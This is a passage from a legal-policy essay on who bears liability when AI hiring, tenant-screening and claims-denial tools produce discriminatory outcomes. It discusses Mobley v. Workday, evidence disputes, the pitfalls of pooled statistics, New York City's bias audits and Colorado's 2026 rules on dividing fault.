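The second employer's record is also ambiguous until we know how it treated people with "strong" ratings. If it advanced 22% of them, its recruiters hardly used the rating. If it advanced 90%, they may have followed the rating, or they may have independently reached the same conclusions from the applicants' qualifications. Opening a file does not prove much either, because the employer could truthfully say that a person had looked at all 1,000 applications even if a recruiter spent only four seconds on each.

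Chang suggests that plaintiffs could begin with public evidence, such as a vendor's advertised reduction in screening time. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 300 applications needs ten hours. If a product cuts that by 75%, she spends two and a half hours, so she must be skipping most of the files or reading each for about 30 seconds. The advertised reduction is therefore a fair reason to let a case go to discovery, though it is weak evidence of what any particular customer did.

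The essay also relies on two Supreme Court decisions to argue that a biased recommendation can still create liability when a person makes the final decision. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than white ones. The Court held that the Black candidates eliminated by the test could still sue. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital executive fired a man after reviewing his file, but two supervisors hostile to his military service had influenced the decision. The Court held that the executive's own judgment did not automatically protect the employer. Both cases help on causation, but the defendant in each was the employer, so neither shows that a company becomes an agent because an employer follows its advice. They would help the clerk more against the hospital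 than against the vendor.

This test also creates a difficulty for the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, whom Chang supports. A vendor selling the same product to two employers could be one's agent and not the other's, because their recruiters have different habits. That is close to Workday's argument that a court must go job by job. Judge Lin's approach requires only that the AI took part and the employer received the result, which suits a group lawsuit much better. However, it includes people whose scores went to a recruiter who never looked at them.

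### How far people follow a recommendation

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 hiring scenarios. Participants chose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates. The researchers made the résumés comparable in quality and used names and memberships to indicate race. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that favored one racial group.

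People chose the groups at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations showed no racial preference. When the AI favored a group, people chose that group's candidates in up to 90% of decisions, depending on the experimental condition. The recommendations influenced even some participants who considered them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

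These results suggest that an override button is not enough to remove bias, but the design probably overstates how often a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. When two candidates are equally good, a participant loses nothing by following the AI's suggestion and may reasonably use it as a tiebreaker. A payroll manager has a reason to disagree with a "low" rating if they can see that the candidate has run the same system for 15 years.

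Even experienced professionals can defer too readily to a score. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that some of them used. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. If that result holds in ordinary workplaces, employers will check a tool least carefully when they have come to trust it, and may then miss a mistake that affects only one group.

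There is also good evidence that some managers decide independently of the score. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three colors by predicted performance, and managers could, and often did, hire against its recommendation. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error rather than useful knowledge. For liability purposes, though, a bad decision is still the manager's own. A vendor whose customers often override its scores could plausibly say that it only gave advice.

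People follow recommendations closely in some settings and ignore them in others, so a court cannot use a percentage from a laboratory to determine what the hospital's recruiter did. Participants in an experiment have no vacancy to fill and no supervisor asking why they passed over the top-rated candidate. They also see every candidate they are supposed to judge. A working recruiter may never see the clerk's name if the software puts it on the eighth page, and then it hardly matters whether she tends to follow the scores. Still, the experiments are good reason not to assume that a person exercised independent judgment just because she could have disagreed with a score. An expert could cite them to make that point, but would still need evidence about the employer.

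### Tenant scores and claims denials

The argument about human review can lead to different results, as two cases outside hiring show. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, filed in Massachusetts in 2022, Mary Louis alleged that a landlord had turned her down because of a low SafeRent score. She had a housing voucher that would have covered much of her rent. She and the other plaintiffs said the score gave too little weight to vouchers and disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions, but the management company had told Louis by email that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

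That email is striking evidence of reliance, but it might show only that the management company had a policy of following the score, which a landlord is free to do. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the main housing discrimination claims proceed, assuming the allegations were true. She did not accept that a landlord's final say put the scoring company outside the Fair Housing Act. SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. The company agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to limit its use of scores and recommendations for voucher holders. The case therefore ended without a finding about who had made the decision, unlike *CoreLogic*, where the judge found after a trial that the landlord had.

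*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns patients in private Medicare plans who needed care after leaving the hospital. Their families allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient should need care, and cut off payment based on those estimates, overriding the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care, and that medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

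The allegations about human review in *Lokken* are more specific than those in most hiring cases. The plaintiffs say the company told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, later narrowed the target to 1%, and disciplined employees who deviated. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave an employee very little room to act on what she saw in a patient's file. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but these may not be representative of all denials, because very few patients appeal and those who do may have the best cases.

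In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith proceed because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not find that an algorithm had made the decisions. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the case as ongoing.

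SafeRent cited the landlord's judgment to avoid responsibility for the result, whereas UnitedHealth promised that professionals would exercise their judgment and may have broken that promise if they merely approved the algorithm's estimate. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* also do not need to show that a separate vendor was UnitedHealth's agent, because they are suing the insurer over its own contract. A job applicant normally has no such contract with the hospital, but an employer that tells applicants "a recruiter reads every application" could have that statement used against it if its records show otherwise.

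### The records that would show who decided

The first evidence to check would be the employer's settings, which should show whether Candidate Skills Match was on when the clerk applied, whether any rule rejected applicants automatically, and who wrote that rule. If the hospital turned the feature on a week after rejecting her, her claim about that feature fails, whatever other customers did.

If the feature was on, the next step is to find out what the recruiter saw and did. A log might show that the software ranked the clerk 212th, that nobody opened her file, and that a recruiter rejected 250 people with one click. Or it might show that the recruiter spent six minutes on her résumé and wrote a note about her lack of hospital experience. Both histories could produce the same rejection email, and neither a person's name on the final action nor the time the email was sent would show which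 one happened.

The information shown to the person deciding matters, as well as the decision she enters. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, an immigration case that Cen and colleagues discuss, the government described its Chinook software as a user interface that displayed applicants' information to visa officers. It also showed a risk score from another algorithm and let officers select from prepared reasons for refusing a visa. An officer made each decision, but the software could influence both the decision and the explanation for it. In a hiring case, a court would therefore want to know whether the recruiter recorded her reason before or after she saw the score, and whether she wrote it herself rather than choosing it from a list.

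Instructions and performance targets would help explain the logs. A recruiter who needs a manager's approval to override a score is less independent than one who can override it freely, even if neither has ever tried. This is why the alleged 1% target is important in *Lokken*.

The most useful evidence may come from employers that turned a feature on partway through the period. If the hospital advanced 12% of applicants like the clerk before it started using the ratings and 2% afterward, with similar jobs and competition, the ratings probably changed its decisions. If the figure stayed at 12%, they probably did not. Comparing these periods would also help show whether an employer relied on the ratings or merely agreed with them, which a count of overrides cannot show.

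In *Mobley*, no single party holds all of this evidence. In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court found that Workday keeps the data in separate, password-protected customer accounts that its contracts prevent it from freely accessing. The plaintiffs may have to ask the employers for the data, though they chose not to sue them. Employers have reason to be careful about what they hand over, because a log showing that nobody opened the low-rated files would support the argument that the vendor was an agent and would also be evidence against the employer.

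## Whether the people harmed can prove their case

The payroll clerk could prove who is legally responsible and still lose, because she also has to show that the tool rated older people lower. She has only one rejection email, and she would need the scores, ages and outcomes of many applicants. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have spent much of their lawsuit trying to get that kind of evidence.

### How companies resist disclosure

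Cen and colleagues studied how people try to obtain evidence when they sue over AI and older automated systems, or defend themselves against criminal charges based on them. They started with cases they already knew or found in a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and used AI tools to search legal databases. This was a sensible approach because judges often settle disputes over evidence in orders that are hard to find, but it favors famous cases. The study is good evidence of which arguments companies use, but it doesn't show how often plaintiffs succeed.

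A company may argue that the evidence is unnecessary because a general description of its method is enough, because the developer's own validation studies are sufficient, or because a person made the decision and the software is therefore irrelevant. It may also argue that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or take too much work.

Together these can produce a circular demand, in which the judge asks the plaintiff to justify her request with evidence that the system did something wrong, but the company holds that evidence. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof." In *Mehrara*, the Canadian visa case, the court accepted the government's description of its Chinook software as only a display. It therefore saw little relevance in the visa officers' working notes, so the applicants could not check whether the description was true. The government had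 also been deleting Chinook's spreadsheets every day.

TrueAllele is a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in criminal cases where the two sides fought over access to its source code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. A New Jersey appeals court granted access in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the developer or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. The court also cited a similar program whose code contained a flaw that no validation study had caught.

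Many of the courts behind the 21 refusals relied on earlier rulings and the same studies, so the refusals are not independent of one another. They are also weak evidence of the clerk's chances, since she doesn't much need source code. A criminal defendant faces a single DNA result with no known right answer to compare it with, so an error may be visible only in the code. But if a hiring tool marks down older applicants, its ratings of thousands of people will show the pattern.

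Sometimes the evidence plaintiffs need doesn't exist. CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants who matched a criminal record, so nobody could compare them with everyone the company had screened. In 2026 the Second Circuit upheld CoreLogic's trial victory on the housing claim, because the link between its conduct and the harm was too remote, and reversed the award on the consumer-report claim, leaving no judgment against the company. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about a formula that set budgets for disabled people in Idaho, the plaintiffs obtained the formula, its weights and the participants' data. They also asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but the state had never run any.

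### The discovery orders in *Mobley*

The plaintiffs first needed to know which employers had used Workday's AI features. In August 2025 they proposed that people joining the age collective choose employers from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers and might hurt its competitive position, HR Dive reported. Judge Lin accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that disclosing even a general customer list could harm Workday.

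The judge's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) had applicants type in employers' names for the outside administrator to check. Workday had to pay for the manual matching, and for a second check if its list of AI users proved incomplete. At final certification, the plaintiffs must still show that the tool did not recommend the people who passed that check, and the judge expected the plaintiffs to get that information from Workday's customers. Workday argued in November 2026 that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the 15,000 members, but that argument rests partly on a gap in records that its own customers hold.

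The plaintiffs' lawyers are responsible for some of that gap. They received a customer list on October 7, 2025. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), issued on January 14, Judge Lin wrote that they still had not sent a single subpoena, a legal demand for evidence from someone outside the case. The judge added that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had apparently not even downloaded some of the documents Workday gave them. Cen and colleagues correctly describe Workday and its customers as each sending the plaintiffs to the other, but they leave out the months in which the plaintiffs' lawyers did not pursue the evidence.

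The dispute over bias testing lasted more than a year. The plaintiffs asked for the data on applicants' group membership that they believed Workday had used to test its models for bias. Workday said no such data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, accepted this in a discovery order of May 19, 2025. According to Cen and colleagues, Workday had reasoned that Candidate Skills Match is "an algorithm, not a model." The plaintiffs replied that Workday had said in its AI Fact Sheet that it had tested the feature for bias.

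Workday had tested its software for bias but said the tests were confidential. On May 29, 2026, Judge Beeler agreed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not facts, and the plaintiffs argued that test data and code are facts. The judge held that the privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the testing was for legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

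She relied on an earlier Georgia case, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. The Georgia court distinguished raw data, which a company cannot withhold as privileged, from a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyze it, which can reveal legal strategy. Judge Lin let her ruling stand on June 24, but it doesn't bind other courts.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in the Fact Sheet. Judge Beeler disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, warns that Workday would put the privilege at risk if it argued in court that the tests had found no bias. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret, as long as it doesn't use them to defend itself.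 There is an argument for allowing this, since vendors might test less if plaintiffs could obtain every result. But the secrecy is much easier to justify if plaintiffs can get the raw data and run their own tests.

They could not get it from Workday, because the same order denied them its customers' applicant data. Judge Beeler relied on a contract under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday disclose the data if a court orders it to. However, Maatman and colleagues explain that the judge thought a company controls data only if it has a legal right to obtain them on demand. She therefore would not order Workday to hand over the data, because it had no right to them without an order. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. She encouraged the two sides to negotiate a solution.

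Workday did agree to produce the data it used to train the part of the software that represents skills. Cen and colleagues point out that this data is a poor substitute because it shows what the software learned from, not how it rated anyone.

The plaintiffs won access to records about Workday's own workforce. These include its EEO-1 reports, which count employees by job category, race and sex, and documents connected with the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so Judge Beeler considered the records relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. The records will probably not prove much, because headcounts do not show who applied or how the tool rated them, and EEO-1 reports do not cover age. Under Judge Lin's 2024 ruling, even proof that Workday knew of a disparity would not establish intent.

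### UnitedHealth's attempt to narrow the evidence

In *Lokken*, the case over the nH Predict algorithm, UnitedHealth tried to limit what the plaintiffs could investigate. In August 2025 it asked the court to divide discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used the algorithm in place of doctors when it denied care to the named plaintiffs. Discovery about everyone else would follow only if the case survived summary judgment.

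Under that plan, UnitedHealth might have won by showing that a doctor had signed each of those denials, before anyone learned how often its doctors departed from the algorithm. Magistrate Judge Elkins rejected the plan that September. She reasoned that it could force the plaintiffs to go through discovery and summary judgment twice, and that UnitedHealth had resisted discovery throughout the case.

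According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth were denied the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines but won access to the other material they wanted, including documents about whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' judgment. That puts them in a better position than the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, because UnitedHealth made the decisions itself and so holds the patients' files and its instructions to staff.

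### Why pooled figures mislead

Suppose the clerk's lawyers do obtain ratings and outcomes from every employer that used the tool. They might be tempted to add them all together. Here is what could happen with two employers:

| | Older applicants | Older who advanced | Younger applicants | Younger who advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Employer B | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
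| Combined | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 460 (46%) |

Dividing 14% by 46% gives about 0.30, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet neither employer treated the two groups differently. The gap arises because most of the older people applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

Pooling data across jobs can also hide a real disparity. For example, two jobs might each attract 100 older and 100 younger applicants. If 30% of the older and 50% of the younger applicants advance for the first job, and the rates are reversed for the second, each group's combined rate is 40%.

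Anyone suing one vendor over many employers faces a serious problem, because a total for all the employers would mix any effect of the software with differences in who applied where. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to Workday, the classes proposed in *Mobley* cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers. The plaintiffs therefore have to compare older and younger applicants for the same job, and then combine those comparisons. Comparing the software's ratings rather than the final hires also helps, since employers' own preferences affect who gets hired.

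At least for the statistics, this doesn't support Workday's argument that a court must go job by job. Imagine 500 openings that each attract 20 older and 20 younger applicants, and a tool that rates 5 of the older and 7 of the younger ones "good." A difference of two people for one opening could easily be chance. But over all 500 openings, the tool would have rated 2,500 of 10,000 older applicants and 3,500 of 10,000 younger ones "good," and chance could not plausibly explain that. Combining the openings is safe here because every opening has the same mix of ages. An expert can do such a calculation for thousands of jobs at once, but only with records showing who applied for which job.

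### One vendor's results at 156 employers

Researchers have obtained this kind of data from a different vendor, pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that went through pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022, made by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, and applicants who score 0.5 or more are recommended. Pymetrics had no power to edit or veto the research.

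Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, even after a correction for testing so many positions. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with such a disparity.

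The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every application had that same chance of rejection, independent of the others, only about 1 person in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, at least one model recommended each person. An applicant would still need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%.

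That pattern alone isn't evidence of discrimination. pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, and even an accurate test would keep rejecting people who did badly on it. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large companies, where the rejections appeared independent of one another. But such experiments use invented applicants with deliberately comparable résumés, so there is less reason to expect the same applicants to be rejected repeatedly. The study also assumes that employers rejected everyone who wasn't recommended, which is reasonable when a position attracts 2,400 applicants but may not always be true.

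The study is most useful for showing how little information each company has. An employer that rejects the clerk cannot tell that nine others using the same vendor also rejected her. The vendor sees all ten ratings but may not know her race or age. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and race is missing for about 60% of applicants. A developer that supplied a general-purpose model to the vendor might have neither the ratings nor the demographic data. Measuring bias across the market requires combining these records, which Bommasani and colleagues could do only because a vendor agreed.

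### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make evidence of bias available without a lawsuit. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audits report selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but they don't have to cover age, so they would not help someone trying to prove age discrimination.

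The law has produced few audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not all have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, usually without having to explain the decision, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit report broke the law or was exempt.

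Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but the city has done little to find violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office called the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, a poor way to find violations of a disclosure law because candidates who receive no notice may not know that software scored them.

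Even a published audit can mislead, because the city's rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The report may then contain only pooled figures like those that made pymetrics look fair. But mandatory audits have an advantage over Workday's internal testing, because a company that tests its software to comply with a regulation will find it harder to claim that it did so to get legal advice, as Houston Harbaugh warns its clients.

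### What disclosure would change

Cen and colleagues propose a test for deciding what a company must disclose:

1. The judge asks whether the plaintiff can already prove her claim, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. The request goes forward only if the answers are no and yes.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access to the plaintiff by the risk to the company. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the pattern she is suing over. In a hiring case, the minimum might be a chance to run the tool, the employer's settings and a sample of anonymized applications.
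3. The company can offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it would let the plaintiff prove the same thing and would not lower the ratio.

The test sensibly starts from what the claim requires, but its arithmetic could favor too much disclosure. Cen and colleagues measure the benefit of access by what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate it herself. Suppose recreating the minimum access would cost $200,000, and granting it would expose the vendor to an expected loss of $50,000, a ratio of 4. Recreating the entire model might cost $50 million, and disclosing it might expose the vendor to an expected loss of $5 million, a ratio of 10. The test would then favor giving the clerk a model she doesn't need, although Cen and colleagues expect such requests to fail. A judge would do better to ask how much each kind of access would help prove the claim.

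A fairly modest disclosure would be enough for the clerk. She needs one row for each application, without names, showing the job, the date, whether the AI feature was on, the rating, whether anyone opened the file, whether the person advanced, and a graduation year. With those records, an expert could compare older and younger applicants for the same jobs. It would also help the clerk to submit test résumés. If a résumé's rating fell from "good" to "low" when she replaced a newer payroll program with an older one, she would know what had caused the difference. The vendor could keep its source code and model secret.

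American judges can penalize a company that defies a disclosure order, much as the EU's product directive lets courts presume a defect. In *Mobley*, though, Judge Beeler never ordered Workday to produce the applicant data. If the plaintiffs eventually get the data from employers, it could help either side. Equal ratings for older and younger applicants to the same jobs would badly damage the age claim and give Workday a better defense than a lack of evidence. If older applicants consistently received lower ratings, the dispute would shift to whether Workday and the employers can justify the criteria behind them.

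## How losses are divided: state statutes, contracts and insurance

Suppose the payroll clerk gets the records, proves that the tool rated older applicants lower, and wins. The court has then decided who is liable to her, but not who will finally pay. State law may split the judgment between the hospital and the vendor, and their contract or insurance may then shift the loss again. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets unusually detailed rules for the split, but it applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, so no court has interpreted it yet.

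### A $1 million judgment under different rules

Suppose the clerk and other older applicants together win $1 million, and the jury finds the vendor 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. The hospital pays the vendor $50,000 a year for the tool.

If each defendant owes only its own share (several liability), the vendor owes $600,000 and the hospital owes $400,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicants do not receive its $600,000.

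Under joint and several liability, the applicants can collect the whole $1 million from either the hospital or the vendor, which can then try to recover the other's share. If one is bankrupt, the other pays the full amount.

A contract can change the result again. Suppose the applicants collect the full judgment from the hospital, which then asks a solvent vendor for its $600,000 share. If the hospital's contract with the vendor caps reimbursement at one year's fees, here $50,000, the hospital bears 95% of the judgment though it was 40% at fault.

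| Rule | Applicants receive | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its share | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Each pays its share, vendor insolvent | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Either can be made to pay all, vendor insolvent | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Either can be made to pay all, hospital insolvent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Hospital pays all, contract caps reimbursement | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |

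In the last row, the cap saves the vendor $550,000, but only because the hospital paid first. The applicants never signed the contract, so it cannot limit what the vendor owes them, and the cap saves the vendor nothing when each defendant pays its own share.

### Which rule Colorado chose

The Act defines "developer" to include companies that sell or license a tool as well as those that build one, so the clerk's screening vendor is a developer. The Act exempts hospitals from most of its duties, except when they make employment decisions.

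In a discrimination suit under state law, the court must allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation." The Act does not create joint and several liability except where existing law permits it, and existing Colorado law mostly does not. Under *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, as reproduced by Public.Law, no defendant pays more than its own percentage of fault unless the defendants consciously conspired to do wrong. Colorado's text therefore best supports the first two rows of the table.

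That reading is not certain. The older statute covers suits over "a death or an injury to person or property," and a lost job may not count as any of these. The new Act also has an unclear sentence, which provides that nothing in the section apportions liability "to a claimant" where existing law does not. This probably stops a company from blaming the clerk for part of her own loss, but her lawyer could argue that it preserves any right she has to collect the full amount from one defendant.

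An abandoned proposal makes the first reading more likely. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who also sponsored the 2026 Act, introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) in a special session. As introduced, the bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, expressly overriding the older statute. A developer could have avoided this liability by showing that the deployer misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically disallowed it. Legislators cut the bill down to a delay of the state's earlier AI law, and the 2026 Act does not expressly override the older statute.

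The agency theory could still change the split. If the vendor was the hospital's agent, agency law would normally make the hospital liable for the vendor's share as well as its own, and the exception for existing law arguably allows this.

The older statute also lets a defendant blame a company the plaintiff didn't sue. If the clerk sued only the hospital, the hospital would generally have 90 days to name the vendor. A jury could then assign 60% of the fault to the vendor, and she would collect only the hospital's 40% unless she added the vendor to the case. In Colorado, Derek Mobley, who sued only a vendor, and Arshon Harper, who sued only an employer, could each lose part of their damages this way.

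### When the vendor is outside the split

A developer is liable under this section only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for." If the hospital ranks applicants with a tool sold for scheduling interviews, the vendor owes nothing under the section. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) compares this to off-label use of a drug.

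Any one of the six verbs is enough, so the limit is narrower than it first looks. A vendor might tell customers in its manual never to reject anyone on the basis of a score alone, but promise on its website to screen out weak candidates automatically. The vendor has then advertised the use it forbids in the manual, and the manual should not protect it.

The company that trained the underlying model can more easily avoid being treated as a developer. A component maker counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a decision tool, or did something similar. It doesn't count if someone built the component into the tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model on standard terms can usually say it didn't know about the hospital's screening tool.

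It is less clear whether the Act makes it easier to sue the vendor. The section provides that a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination suit under state law. The clerk could argue that she therefore need not prove that the vendor was anyone's agent. The vendor would answer that the Act expressly creates no new private right of action, and that she must still find a provision of the older discrimination law that covers the vendor. Her reading gives the provision more legal effect, but a court could reasonably adopt either one.

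### Indemnity clauses that Colorado voids

The Act voids any contract term that protects a developer or deployer from liability for its own violations of Colorado discrimination law. The hospital and the vendor therefore cannot agree to cover each other's shares of the judgment ($400,000 and $600,000, respectively). The ban also covers promises to "defend," so it may apply to the hospital's legal bills too. Bowen (2026), a lawyer who advises financial companies, calls this a notable departure from standard vendor contracts. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises businesses to check their existing AI agreements for conflicting terms.

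Suppose instead that the hospital paid the whole judgment and the vendor had promised to reimburse it for the vendor's own share. That promise should be enforceable, because it makes the vendor pay only for its own fault. Colorado's similar ban for construction contracts expressly allows a company to promise indemnity up to its own percentage of fault. The AI statute has no such provision, though the words "own acts or omissions" suggest the same result.

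There are several gaps in the ban:

- The hospital can still promise to protect the vendor against claims arising from off-label use, as long as the vendor supplied the documentation that the Act requires.
- The ban concerns Colorado discrimination law. If the applicants win under federal law instead, the Act does not void a clause that shifts that loss.
- The Act does not mention liability caps, and it leaves other commercial terms enforceable.

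The last gap matters most for the $50,000 cap. The vendor would argue that the cap is an ordinary price term. The hospital would respond that making it pay $550,000 of the vendor's share has "the effect of" holding the vendor harmless, which the Act forbids. The hospital has the better argument when the cap is tiny compared with the loss. But the dispute arises only if the hospital has paid more than its share, which would never happen under the more likely reading of the Act.

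### What the 2024 Act would have required

Colorado's new Act on automated decision-making passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Act replaced *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which never took effect.

The 2026 Act drops several duties that the 2024 Act would have imposed. Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact at least once a year. A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers. Developers would also have had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how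 they managed the risks.

The 2024 Act had no rules for dividing a loss. When the legislature added a division of fault, it also stopped requiring the paperwork that would have helped a jury decide each company's share. An annual assessment might have shown that the hospital knew older applicants were getting low ratings, or that the vendor had failed to warn the hospital. Without those documents, the two companies will have to prove each other's fault from emails and test results, some of which may be privileged.

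The new Act does give the clerk some rights. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the hospital must describe the role the tool played and tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer. She can ask for factual errors to be corrected, but not scores or predictions. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." Both companies must keep records of their compliance for three years.

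If they ignore these duties, she cannot sue over it, because only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before he acts. The law covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits, but the legislature gave his department only $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would need 0.4 of an employee.

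The attorney general must also write rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to August 11, 2026, with a hearing on October 26. One open question, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, is how to allocate responsibilities when a deployer relies on a tool that a vendor operates, as in the clerk's case. An October draft kept the January 1 start, but the department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

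### Connecticut and Illinois

Some of Connecticut's new AI duties began on October 1, 2026, including a requirement that employers disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's Act both stop employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, and Colorado's Act applies the same rule to developers.

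Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, puts its duties on the employer. An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion or firing, or use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, and it must give notice when it uses AI for these purposes. Unlike Colorado's notice rules, these provisions are part of a civil rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act, which individuals can enforce, first through a state agency and then in court.

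An applicant in Illinois therefore has a clearer claim against the hospital than one in Colorado, but neither Illinois nor Connecticut divides the loss between the employer and the vendor. If the hospital pays, it must rely on its contract or general state law to recover any of the money. California instead targets the vendor through a broad definition of an employer's agent.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

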